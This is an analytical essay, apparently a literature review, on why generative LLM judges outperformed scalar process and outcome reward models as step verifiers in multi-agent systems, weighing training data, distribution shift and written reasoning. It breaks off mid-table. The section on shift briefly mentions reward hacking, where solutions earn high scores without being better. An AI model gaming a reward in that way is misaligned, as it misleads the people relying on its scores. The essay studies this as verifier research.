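A generative judge helped train the scalar process reward model (PRM) that a generative judge later outperformed. The PRM's labels were not purely forecasts of success. Its training data was narrow because the solutions were all mathematical and all came from one family of models.

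Filtering also discards examples on which the Monte Carlo test and the judge disagree, instead of correcting their labels. Candidate B would pass the test and fail the judge's check, so it would be dropped from the training set. For nearly every wrong step that remains, none of the eight completions recovered from the error. The PRM therefore saw few errors that someone later fixes, which one would expect in a system with a checking agent. Its 53.9% on right answers with wrong steps suggests that it can still recognise some of them.

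### Preferences between complete responses

The outcome reward model in *MAS-ProVe* learned only from pairs of replies to the same conversation, with the Bradley-Terry loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million such pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them.

The team labelled the pairs in two stages. In the first, people carefully checked a small set, using search engines for factual claims and having a language model run any code. A group of language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. After each round, the team tested the current reward model on the human-labelled set and looked for new pairs resembling the ones it got wrong, up to eight for each mistake. The first stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. In the second, reward models and language models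 sorted through tens of millions more without human help.

The resulting training data covers a broad range of subjects, including mathematics and code, but every example is a complete reply. The breadth seems to help when the model judges complete replies. Another 8-billion-parameter model in the series averaged 79.3 across seven reward-model benchmarks, while GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, averaged 70.4. A general inability of scalar models to compete with judges therefore doesn't explain what held the Skywork model back in multi-agent systems.

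### What the judges learned from

FARE-20B, the trained judge, was trained on the widest range of evaluation data. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, put together 2.5 million examples of five tasks: comparing two responses, finding wrong steps, rating a response from 1 to 5, deciding whether an answer is right using a reference answer, and deciding the same without one. The subjects include mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

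About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. The team made the rest, partly by breaking correct tool calls, for instance by adding an extra argument. For questions with known answers, they sampled up to 20 responses per question, drawing on 12 models, and sorted them into right and wrong.

The training data contain the correct verdicts but usually no written evaluations to imitate, so FARE-20B learned from its own. It wrote four evaluations for each example, and the team discarded those with the wrong verdict and trained the model on one of the rest, chosen at random. An evaluation with the right verdict passes this filter even if its reasoning is poor, which adds noise to the training data. When the task is to pick the better of two responses, a model guessing at random would get at least one of four verdicts right 94% of the time.

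FARE-20B's step-level examples, like the PRM's, are all mathematics. Yet as a judge in *MAS-ProVe*, it did as well as GPT-5-mini on GAIA's web searches. A model that learned to check steps only in mathematics can evidently still steer well on other tasks. The rest of its training, or that of the general-purpose model it was built on, presumably made up for the lack of other step-level examples.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5-mini's training data, but *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes how such models are usually trained. In pretraining, they learn to predict text using trillions of words or word fragments from many sorts of text, including code, arguments and dialogue. They then learn from examples of good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, they attempt tasks and earn a reward when a program confirms that the result is right. This last stage may also teach them to check their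 own work, because noticing a mistake in time earns the reward.

General-purpose models trained to reason at length are good at finding wrong steps even without further training as evaluators. In the ProcessBench results that Xu and colleagues report, the open model that FARE-20B is built on scored 73.9, about the same as the specialist PRM's 73.5. Further training raised FARE-20B's score to 84.4. GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5-mini, scored 82.1. Older general-purpose models that weren't trained to reason at length did worse, with GPT-4o scoring 61.9.

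### The two scalar models compared

In *MAS-ProVe*, the outcome reward model, trained on broad data, beat the mathematics PRM in 28 of 36 settings. This is the paper's best clue to the effect of training data. Both models score one candidate at a time and write nothing, so the difference can't come from written reasoning or from seeing the candidates together.

Many of those wins are small, and one is by 0.01 points. By the rough test used earlier, the outcome reward model still has eight clear wins and one clear loss.

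The lead is consistent with broad data helping, but the models differ in several other ways. One learned from preferences and started from Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. The other learned from labels of right and wrong and started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialized for mathematics.

Results from Zhang and colleagues make it less likely that training on complete responses was itself the advantage. They compared an outcome reward model with a PRM, both 72-billion-parameter models from the Qwen mathematics family. The PRM was slightly better at picking one of eight finished solutions (69.3% to 68.9%) and far better on ProcessBench (78.3 to 38.9). The outcome reward model therefore had no lead when both models specialised in mathematics. However, these were finished solutions by a single model, and the order could be different for an agent's half-finished work.

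The size of the lead on each test gives the explanation less support. The lead was similar on all three tests (2.5 points on AIME24, 2.9 on AIME25 and 3.2 on GAIA), as was the judge's lead over the PRM.

### Changing only the range of subjects

In a cleaner test of breadth, Zeng and colleagues first measured how well existing mathematics PRMs work on other subjects, using multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. A Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution's score was the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps. The system then added up the scores of the solutions that gave the same answer, instead of counting them as votes.

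Using the best existing PRM, an earlier Qwen model that Zeng and colleagues describe as trained on PRM800K, beat a plain majority vote by 4.8 points in mathematics. The gain averaged only 0.7 points across the other subjects and was 0.2 points in history.

VersaPRM is a mathematics PRM trained further on 84,098 solutions from all 14 fields. A larger Llama model looked for the first wrong step in each solution, using instructions that included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. The team checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. Without the definitions and the answer, the labeller's agreement with the manual checks fell from 83% to 7% on solutions that it had originally passed as correct. This suggests that a judge's labels can be as fragile as Monte Carlo labels, though for different reasons.

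VersaPRM beat the mathematics PRMs in every field. In law, it improved on the majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen model. It also did better than a mathematics PRM at guiding a search through unfinished solutions, which is closer to a verifier's job in a multi-agent system.

In the most informative comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained one copy of a PRM on only the mathematics portion of the new data and another copy on a random sample of equal size from all the fields. The copy trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too. Since the two copies differed only in the subjects in their training data, this is good evidence that a wider range of subjects makes a better PRM.

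VersaPRM's results are weaker evidence about multi-agent systems. Its training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and the same Llama model wrote the solutions to both, so the test used new questions but not an unfamiliar format.

In another experiment, they trained a PRM built on a Qwen mathematics model on the multi-domain data, and it did worse than the one built on Llama. They attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge. The two scalar reward models in *MAS-ProVe* are built on the same two families, so some of the Skywork model's lead may come from Llama's pretraining rather than from later training to give scores.

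### Why did the PRM lose on mathematics?

Training on a narrow range of subjects can't fully explain why the PRM did worse than the judge, because GPT-5-mini as a judge also beat the PRM in 21 of the 24 settings on the two mathematics exams.

GPT-5-mini may be better than the PRM at checking mathematics. The ProcessBench scores support this, since even GPT-5-nano scores more than eight points higher than the PRM. The PRM also learned from the mistakes of Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, but in *MAS-ProVe* it assessed work by GPT-5-mini, whose mistakes may be quite different.

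This doesn't work so well for GPT-4o-mini. The larger GPT-4o scores nearly 12 points below the PRM on ProcessBench, so GPT-4o-mini is probably worse than the PRM at finding wrong steps in ordinary solutions. Yet with agent-level verification, the systems scored higher with GPT-4o-mini as the judge than with the PRM in 10 of 12 settings on the mathematics exams.

The PRM lost its advantage once the mathematics came from a team of agents. The format of the runs may have been unfamiliar to it, and that would still be a problem with its training data. Another possible explanation is that the judge could see all three candidates together. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it does make it unlikely that the PRM simply lacked mathematical skill.

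### Practice with tools

If format matters as much as subject, training on interactive tasks might improve a verifier even in fields those tasks don't cover. *To Mix or To Merge* reports a result of this kind. The study fine-tuned one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 14 million examples, then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following or agent tasks. The agent copy was trained on about 10,000 workplace-assistant tasks that take several rounds of tool use, and its reward depended on the final state of the environment.

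Each copy then judged its own attempts at four tests covering mathematics, coding, science and instruction following. In one version of the judging task it saw only the final answer, and in the other it saw only the reasoning and had to decide whether this was enough to support a correct answer. The table shows the average judging scores.

| Reinforcement learning | Judging the answer | Judging the reasoning |
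|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Agent tasks | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Five separate models, merged | 80.6 | 82.3 |

The agent copy was the best judge of reasoning on all four tests, although its reinforcement learning covered none of those subjects. The proposed explanation is that a model using tools has to keep checking the results it gets and whether it is still making progress toward its goal. GPT-5-mini can call tools, so its training probably included similar practice. Neither reward model in *MAS-ProVe* had such training.

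The mathematics copy's results fit the idea that narrow training makes a narrower verifier. Its score rose from 91.8 to 93.8 in mathematical reasoning but fell from 73.4 to 56.2 in science. This model writes out its assessments, so generative judges can have this problem too.

However, the copy with the broadest training, which covered all five areas at once, was by far the worst at judging reasoning. Merging the weights of the five separate models avoided most of the damage. How developers combine the data can evidently matter more than how broad it is.

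These scores are not directly comparable because each copy judged its own work, and some produced much better work than others. The copy trained on everything solved about 93% of the instruction-following tasks, yet scored 27.5 when judging its reasoning on them. If the score is plain accuracy, approving every attempt would have scored about 93, so this copy must have rejected most of its own good work or failed to give a readable verdict on it. Unreadable verdicts counted as rejections, so some of its apparent collapse could be a formatting problem.

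On the mathematics benchmark AIME24, the agent copy couldn't have scored 95.3 by always giving the same verdict, because it solved only about 58% of its attempts. But the copy with no reinforcement learning already scored 91.8 there, so the gain was fairly small. The largest gain was in instruction following, from 72.3 to 88.5. These results all concern a single model judging whole chains of reasoning, with no other agents involved.

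Training a reward model on multi-agent runs is a more direct test of the training-data explanation. Lin and colleagues trained a compact one, which matched a much larger DeepSeek judge on one test and beat it on another when both models were given information about how each system had run.

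## How do multi-agent trajectories differ from what reward models were trained on?

Distribution shift can cause two kinds of error in a reward model. A transcript may differ so much from the training data that the model misinterprets it. The model may also interpret the transcript correctly but give the wrong score, because the right score for a step depends on what happens afterwards, and that changes when other agents take over.

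Venkataramani and colleagues are mostly concerned with unfamiliar transcripts. Yazdani and colleagues discuss both problems when they explain why multi-agent systems need their own PRM.

### What looks unfamiliar

The most basic difference is the size of a step, since one agent's action may combine planning, tool use and a message to another agent. A written solution to the ticket problem would probably split the calculator's work into several steps, each with its own score, but a system choosing between two versions of the calculator's turn needs one score for the whole turn.

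The agents also differ in their roles, instructions and tools, and sometimes in the language model behind them. Their intermediate states therefore come from different distributions, as Yazdani and colleagues put it. The solutions in a mathematics PRM's training data all work towards an answer. In a multi-agent run, one step may be a list of facts, another an objection to another agent's argument, and another a plan for work that hasn't started. It isn't obvious what would make a plan correct in the sense that a line of algebra is.

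Each agent also sees only some of the messages. Suppose the calculator receives the two equations but not the question. It would be right to stop after finding seven tickets of each kind, but a verifier that reads the whole record, including the question, might mark the step down as incomplete. Yazdani and colleagues give their scorer the full record, while each agent sees only the messages it sent or received.

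Multi-agent trajectories can include tool results, which are text that no agent wrote. For GAIA questions, the search agent that Venkataramani and colleagues built for ADAS and MAS-Zero adds up to five search results to its prompt, each with a title, a URL and an extract. Searches can also fail, and an agent that truthfully reports a blocked website has taken a sound step without getting closer to the answer. This rarely happens in a mathematics solution.

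The length of the full history varies by system, averaging about 8,800 tokens (words or word fragments) per question in MaAS but only about 900 in ADAS. Many written solutions to competition problems are at least as long as the average ADAS history, so length is unlikely to be the PRM's main problem in every system. Venkataramani and colleagues tested shorter histories only with judges, so their results don't show whether a shorter history would have helped the reward models.

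Some distribution shifts can occur even with a single agent. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two. The questions may be harder than those in the training data, or the steps may come from a different model, since models of different families and sizes solve the same question differently. Both shifts occur in *MAS-ProVe*, where the PRM scores GPT-5-mini's work on hard exams, but both would also occur if GPT-5-mini worked alone.

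In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out that a reward model learns from a finite set of texts but has to score an enormous number of others. They think this helps explain why a slight rewording can change a score substantially. If so, the role labels and message formats in multi-agent trajectories could change a score even when the reasoning is familiar.

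### When the right score changes

Yazdani and colleagues also note that a run's expected outcome can depend on the order in which agents act or on who can message whom. This could reverse a choice, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a system has to choose between step X, which contains a small mistake, and step Y, which contains no mistake but commits the system to a method that is hard to carry out. When a single solver continues from each step, X leads to a right answer 20% of the time and Y 60% of the time, so Y is better.

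Now add a checking agent that catches 75% of slips, and suppose that 90% of runs succeed once it has caught one. When the checker misses the slip, X succeeds 20% of the time as before. The chance of success after X is now

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725

Y stays at 60% because the checker has nothing to fix in it. X is now the better choice, as it would be with any checker that catches more than about 57% of slips.

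A PRM that had learned the lone solver's success rates perfectly would still choose Y, and the system would lose 12.5 percentage points. This could happen even if neither step looked unusual.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two kinds of error in one equation. In slightly simpler notation, it is

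r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

A process reward model (PRM) gives a partial trajectory a score r. The true chance of success from that point is q₁ if the model that produced the training labels continues, and q₂ if the system now in use does. The difference between r and q₁ is the PRM's error on the task it learned, which usually grows when the input is unfamiliar. The difference between q₁ and q₂ is how much the correct score changes because a different system continues the trajectory.

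If the PRM scores X at 0.3, for instance, its total error in the system with a checker is 0.3 − 0.725 = −0.425. The first bracket contributes 0.1 and the second contributes −0.525. More training on a lone solver's runs could remove the 0.1 but would not change the −0.525.

The second bracket affects a choice only when it differs between the candidates, so a new agent that raised every candidate's chances equally would leave the ranking unchanged. In the ticket problem, a better checker only narrowed the gap between candidates A and B. A reversal needs something like the contrast between X and Y, where later agents can repair one candidate's weakness but not the other's. Such a contrast may be fairly uncommon among three samples from the same agent.

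All of this assumes that the PRM predicts success. If it instead scores whether each step is correct, as in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), X is labeled wrong no matter who continues from it. But a system with a good checker would still do better by choosing X. The PRM in *MAS-ProVe* falls somewhere between the two definitions because of how its developers filtered its labels.

### Did the judge know about later agents?

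A judge could in principle work out that X is better if its instructions mentioned the checker and it knew roughly how reliable the checker is. If the checker catches only half of all slips, X succeeds 55% of the time, and Y is again the right choice.

Venkataramani and colleagues didn't give their judges this information. The general-purpose judge's instructions describe the candidates as AI assistants' responses to a user's prompt and don't mention the agents' roles, who acts next or whether anyone will check the work. FARE-20B's instructions call for a response that is logically sound and free of errors, which would favour Y. A judge might infer what comes next from the history, especially in a system that works in rounds, but it isn't instructed to.

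An early arithmetic slip may do no harm in a multi-agent system, because a later agent can correct it. In one AFlow workflow, whose code is printed in the study, two model calls each produce a solution and a third operation selects one. An agent that writes and runs programs then checks the selected number and returns either that number or a different one it has computed as the system's final answer.

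At the iteration level, the judge's input includes the record of the finished run, with the result of this check, but at the agent level the judge has to compare early solutions with no indication that a check will follow.

The changed target probably doesn't explain the judge's lead over the reward models, because the judge had no better information about the rest of the run than they did. The change may well have made all three verifiers worse. If distribution shift explains the gap, the more likely reason is that unfamiliar transcripts reduced the reward models' performance more than the judge's.

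### Harder mathematics

Researchers have mostly tested verifiers on unfamiliar material by giving them harder mathematics. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to grade-school problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and still harder problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the team kept a solution only if three of them agreed on the result.

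The team also had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks, because some solutions had many fragmentary steps and others had a few long ones. Agents' turns in a multi-agent system aren't redivided in this way.

The table shows F1 scores for some of the models tested. Those in the last three rows are language models prompted to find the first error, so they work as judges.

| Verifier (2024) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
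|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs generalised poorly to harder problems, and that their scores fell more than those of the prompted models. The Skywork PRM, a different model from the Skywork outcome reward model in *MAS-ProVe*, lost about 50 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. GPT-4o lost 26, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, lost 11.

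But the PRM trained on human labels lost only 24 points, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. A scalar PRM can therefore hold up about as well as a prompted model, at least under this kind of shift. Prompting a model as a judge also doesn't guarantee good results. That PRM was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which averaged only 19.9 when prompted to do the same job, compared with 56.5 after training.

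Part of the decline would probably occur even if the problems were familiar. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Forecasting right answers is therefore nearly the same task as finding wrong steps on GSM8K but quite different on Omni-MATH, so even a perfect forecaster would score worse on Omni-MATH, the harder set.

Newer papers report the same pattern. *R-PRM* (2025) reports that most open PRMs still scored between 10 and 40 on harder problems. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 35.2 on GSM8K and 38.8 on MATH, but 17.9 and 18.9 on the two harder sets. A second PRM, trained on different labels, scored 51.8 on GSM8K but 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

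The PRM in *MAS-ProVe* comes from a much stronger family, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall ProcessBench score in its comparison, although the paper's own method beat it on MATH. The PRM's poor results with multi-agent systems are therefore harder to dismiss as the result of choosing a weak mathematics PRM.

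### The same PRM on the same exams

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this PRM on solutions that six open models each wrote alone. The problems came from AIME24 and AIME25, the two exams in *MAS-ProVe*, and from MATH500, a set of more familiar competition problems. For each partial solution, the researchers sampled continuations from the same model to estimate the real chance of success, then compared this estimate with the PRM's score.

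They summarise the result as the expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping the scores into ranges, finding the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each range, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to ranges that contain more scores. A perfectly calibrated PRM has an error of zero.

The error was 0.10 on MATH500 and 0.35 on the AIME exams for solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For solutions by a reasoning model of similar size, it was 0.11 on MATH500 and 0.51 on AIME. An error of 0.51 is like giving a step a score of 0.61 when its real chance of success is 10%. The error was higher on AIME for five of the six models, and most of it came from overestimating success.

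Park and colleagues find this unsurprising, because success depends on which model continues and how it samples, and the PRM receives neither as input. This is another effect of the changed target, though the harder problems probably also made the PRM less accurate. They then fine-tuned the PRM to predict measured success rates, which cut the error from 0.51 to 0.07. Doing the same for a multi-agent system would require running the rest of the system many times from each partial trajectory.

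As Park and colleagues point out, a poorly calibrated PRM can still pick the best candidate if it overestimates them all but ranks them correctly. Their search results suggest that this PRM often ranked candidates well enough. They used it in a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions, tries several next steps for each and continues from the best. They also used it to pick from 64 finished solutions.

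Without the PRM, the six models averaged 7.2% on the two exams. The average rose to 11.1% with beam search and 12.8% when the PRM was used to choose among 64 solutions, and each method helped five of the six models. With 60 questions, one extra correct answer adds 1.7 percentage points, so the gains for individual models are uncertain.

In *MAS-ProVe*, the same PRM raised the average score on AIME24 by only half a point and lowered it on AIME25 by 3.7 points. The contrast is some of the better evidence that the PRM does worse on multi-agent runs in particular, because it rules out the explanation that the PRM is useless on these exams.

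The comparison isn't clean, however. The best of the six models solved only 14% of the questions alone, compared with about half for GPT-5-mini, so it had more room to improve and may have made more obvious mistakes. The searches also considered far more than three candidates. A better test would be to have the PRM steer a single GPT-5-mini agent, which *MAS-ProVe* didn't do.

### Measuring the two errors separately

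Qiao and colleagues tried to observe each part of their equation on mathematics problems with images. They trained a PRM on Monte Carlo labels and first used the same model throughout to continue the solutions. This makes q₁ and q₂ equal, so only the PRM's own error remains. The errors centred on zero for problems like those in the training data but were substantially larger on geometry problems left out of training.

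Next, a weaker model continued the solutions. The PRM now tended to overestimate success even on a familiar set of problems, and did so more strongly on an unfamiliar set. Both kinds of error therefore occur, at least in this setting. Because both are present on the unfamiliar set, the size of the changed-target error is hard to judge from it.

Their remedy combines several estimates of each score. It gives more weight to the estimates that best fit held-out data, then shifts weight towards the lower estimates to counter overestimation. Lowering scores makes sense when a weaker model takes over. In the example with the checker, however, later agents are better at rescuing the run, so X should score higher than the PRM learned, and lowering its score would increase the error.

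Another approach is to have the PRM estimate how reliable its own score is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM to predict a range of plausible success rates instead of a single one. This could help identify transcripts whose scores are uncertain. It would help less with X, which looks like an ordinary step, because the PRM could predict a narrow range around 0.2 for it.

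### Shift doesn't always do much damage

Reward models often remain somewhat useful on new material. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), process reward models trained on a weaker model's solutions still helped choose among solutions by stronger models, though the gains were smaller. There was also reward hacking, in which a solution gets a high score without being better.

*RL of Thoughts* (2025) found that a mathematics PRM's scores for intermediate steps also correlated positively with final success on GPQA (hard science questions) and StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning about everyday facts). The correlations were weak, roughly 0.16 to 0.24 across the benchmarks for one Qwen model. This fits the VersaPRM results, in which mathematics PRMs helped only a little in fields such as law.

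These studies all concern single models. To measure the effect on multi-agent runs directly, researchers could score a set of steps with a PRM and compare how accurately it ranks them when a lone solver continues from each step and when a team does. Any loss of accuracy with the team would come from the changed target. They could then replace the lone solver's steps with the team's own and measure how much more accuracy the PRM loses. A non-exhaustive search found no such study.

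The nearest evidence comes from the reward model that Lin and colleagues trained on multi-agent runs. Given only a description of each system, it did slightly worse than the best prompted judge on HotpotQA and worse than all three prompted judges on BrowseComp-Plus. It matched the DeepSeek judge on HotpotQA (60.0%) and beat it on BrowseComp-Plus (22.6% to 20.8%) only when given the record of each run.

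So a scalar model can match a much larger judge on multi-agent transcripts when its training included them, as the distribution-shift explanation predicts. But the model was choosing between whole systems, not between steps, and the comparison doesn't isolate how much training on multi-agent runs contributed to its performance.

### Judges face unfamiliar transcripts too

Like the reward models, the judges were not trained on multi-agent runs. Distribution shift can therefore explain an advantage for judges only if they lose less accuracy than reward models when moving from ordinary solutions to multi-agent transcripts. A higher score for the judge on those transcripts doesn't establish this, because the judge may already have been more accurate on ordinary solutions.

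Changes in input can affect judges too. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that changing a few words of the instructions could move a judge's F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Some judges also tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution. A similar mismatch is quite possible in *MAS-ProVe*, because the judge is told to assess a final answer that may not exist yet.

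One practical advantage of a judge under distribution shift is that a developer can use its instructions to describe the agents' roles and the checks still to come, without collecting new training data. The scalar reward models in *MAS-ProVe* were not trained to use such a description, and adding one would make their input even less like their training data.

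## Is the advantage due to written reasoning, model size or comparing candidates?

The judge in *MAS-ProVe*, GPT-5-mini, differed from the two reward models in several ways besides its training data. OpenAI hasn't published its size, but it is probably far larger than the reward models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agents also ran on GPT-5-mini. The judge wrote an explanation before giving its verdict, saw all three candidates together and, in the one published example, solved the problem before ranking the candidates. Any of these differences could have produced its lead, and Venkataramani and colleagues didn't vary them one at a time. Other researchers have varied some of them, though mostly with single models rather than multi-agent systems.

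### Solving the problem

A judge's ability to work out the answers itself is unlikely to fully explain its benefit. Venkataramani and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini as a much weaker solver than GPT-5-mini, yet using it as the judge gave about 60% of the benefit of using GPT-5-mini.

The GAIA results support the same conclusion. The judge's instructions mention no search tool, and the systems answered only about a fifth of the GAIA questions correctly, so the judge probably could seldom work out the answer itself. It still raised the average score by 4 points on GAIA, compared with 2 on AIME25.

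GPT-5-mini's advantage over GPT-4o-mini as a judge was about as large in a strong system as in a weak one. With MAS-Zero, whose one-iteration version scored well below GPT-5-mini working alone, the advantage was 5.6 points on AIME24 and 12.2 on AIME25. With Debate, which scores higher than GPT-5-mini does alone, it was 8.9 and 8.5 points. Solving ability may still matter more in weak systems, because a judge that can solve the problem could help them more, but these comparisons don't show that.

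FARE-20B, a different model from the agents, did slightly better as the judge than the agents' own model, which suggests that the judge doesn't need to be the same model as the agents. FARE-20B has only 20 billion parameters, 2.5 times as many as the Skywork reward model, so a judge doesn't have to be very large to beat the reward models in these systems.

### The same base model, with and without written reasoning

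If written reasoning gives judges their advantage, a verifier that writes out its reasoning should beat one that doesn't when both start from the same model. In an early test of this, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (*Generative Verifiers*, 2024) trained Google's open Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to check solutions to grade-school mathematics problems.

One version was an ordinary scalar reward model. Another answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and its score was the probability it gave to "Yes". A third wrote a check of the solution before answering the same question, and the team averaged its score over 32 checks.

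The version that answered immediately did about as well as the scalar model, or slightly better, so replacing a number with a word made little difference. Writing out the check first produced a larger gain.

In one of the study's examples, a customer buys two streaming services that normally cost $10 each and gets 20% off for buying them together. The solution gives the pair's price as $8 instead of $16, yet the scalar model scored it 0.999. The verifier that wrote out its checks recalculated the price and scored the solution 0.0015. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

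The next table shows how the verifiers did on harder mathematics after training only on grade-school problems. For each question, the verifier chose from 32 solutions.

| Subject | No verifier (%) | Scalar model (%) | Written checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

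The advantage of written checks grows from 0.5 to 3.5 points as the subjects get further from the training problems. We would expect this if writing makes a verifier less vulnerable to distribution shift. But the scalar model still achieved most of the improvement in every subject, including 12.1 of the 15.6 points in abstract algebra.

The gap was wider on competition problems from MATH, which the verifiers hadn't trained on either. Choosing from about five solutions with written checks worked as well as choosing from 32 with the scalar model.

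The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The scalar model was trained only on which solutions were correct. The generative verifier was also trained on explanations from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger Google model that was given a reference solution while writing them, and by default it was trained to solve the problems too. It also used far more computing time, although on college mathematics it outperformed the scalar model with a single written check.

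Written reasoning didn't make up for a judge's lack of special training. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted as a judge and also given 32 attempts, did worse than the smaller Gemma models trained to write checks. *MAS-ProVe* might suggest the opposite, but Gemini 1.0 Pro came out before general-purpose models learned to reason at length.

*Process Reward Models That Think* applied the same idea to individual steps. Its verifier, ThinkPRM, started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length, and learned from only 8,000 step labels. It beat a scalar PRM trained from the same model on far more labels. On ProcessBench, it scored up to 8 F1 points higher than scalar PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels. It also beat its base model prompted as a judge, so both the written reasoning and the training helped.

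### Away from the training data

Two other comparisons suggest that generative verifiers perform better on unfamiliar material. In *GRAM* (2025), a scalar reward model did better on 1,000 test examples similar to its training data, while a generative one did better on 3,000 examples from a different benchmark. But the generative model was given both responses together, so its better performance on the different benchmark could come from comparing them.

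*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) avoids most of that problem because it measures how accurately a model forecasts success, not how well it ranks candidates. A generative model's squared error was slightly lower than a scalar model's on familiar mathematics problems and less than half as large on AIME24.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found that generative reward models don't always outperform scalar ones. They built scalar and generative versions of both an outcome reward model and a process reward model, using the same base models for all four. For mathematics, they used R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and for a test covering 14 fields, they used R1-Distill models with 8 and 14 billion.

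The team trained the mathematics versions on PRM800K and the others mostly on the data Zeng and colleagues made for VersaPRM. For the generative versions, QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, wrote example checks, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels.

In mathematics, both generative models beat both scalar models at choosing among finished solutions. Across the 14 fields, the generative outcome model was again the best, and it improved results in every field. But the generative PRM did worse than both scalar models, which were about equal. The pattern was the same when the solutions came from other models.

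The generative PRM followed ThinkPRM's method of checking one step at a time, stopping at the first mistake and rejecting the solution. The longer an error-free solution is, the more likely this method is to reject it. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, it will reject 18% of error-free ten-step solutions and 55% of error-free forty-step ones. The method also rejects solutions that recover from an error. On ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer.

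Lee and colleagues found signs of this. In fields with longer solutions, the generative PRM tended to gain less over simple majority voting (a correlation of −0.61 between solution length and gain), while the generative outcome model tended to gain more (+0.40).

The training data made the problem worse because the filter removed many checks of long solutions. These checks are longer, so they have more chances to disagree with a label. The filter kept 94,156 checks for the generative PRM, compared with 171,780 for the generative outcome model. The PRM therefore judged solutions that were longer than most of those it had trained on, and its results were worst in the fields where this mismatch was largest.

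A model that writes out its reasoning can also suffer from distribution shift. The judge in *MAS-ProVe* is more like the generative outcome model, since it writes freely and then gives one overall ranking. Errors in judging earlier steps should also matter less for this judge, because at agent level all three candidates share the same history.

Lee and colleagues also trained copies of each model on a single field and tested each copy in that field. The scalar models did much worse than when they had trained on all 14 fields, while the generative ones lost little and sometimes improved. Since the field did not change between training and testing, this mainly shows that the scalar models needed more data. It also suggests that the training-data and written-reasoning explanations overlap, because a scalar model has to learn how to score from its labels, while a generative one can draw more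 on reasoning that its base model can already do.

### Does the explanation produce the verdict?

A judge may settle on a verdict before writing reasons that fit it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained judges in a way that makes this visible in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). The judges, built on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, list the criteria that matter for a question, decide which of two responses is better on each, and then give an overall verdict.

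All the judges first learned from example evaluations. One version then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct overall verdicts. The full method, STEP-GRM, also rewards the judge's verdict on each criterion when it matches a separate model's. That model receives the two responses and a single criterion but not the judge's overall verdict, so the judge can't earn this reward by making its reasons match its conclusion. STEP-GRM also uses reference criteria during training to guide what the judge looks for.

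The team tested the judges on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written feedback. A language model turned the feedback into reference verdicts on each criterion.

| Training | Correct overall verdicts (%) | Correct verdicts on criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.8 | 58.6 |
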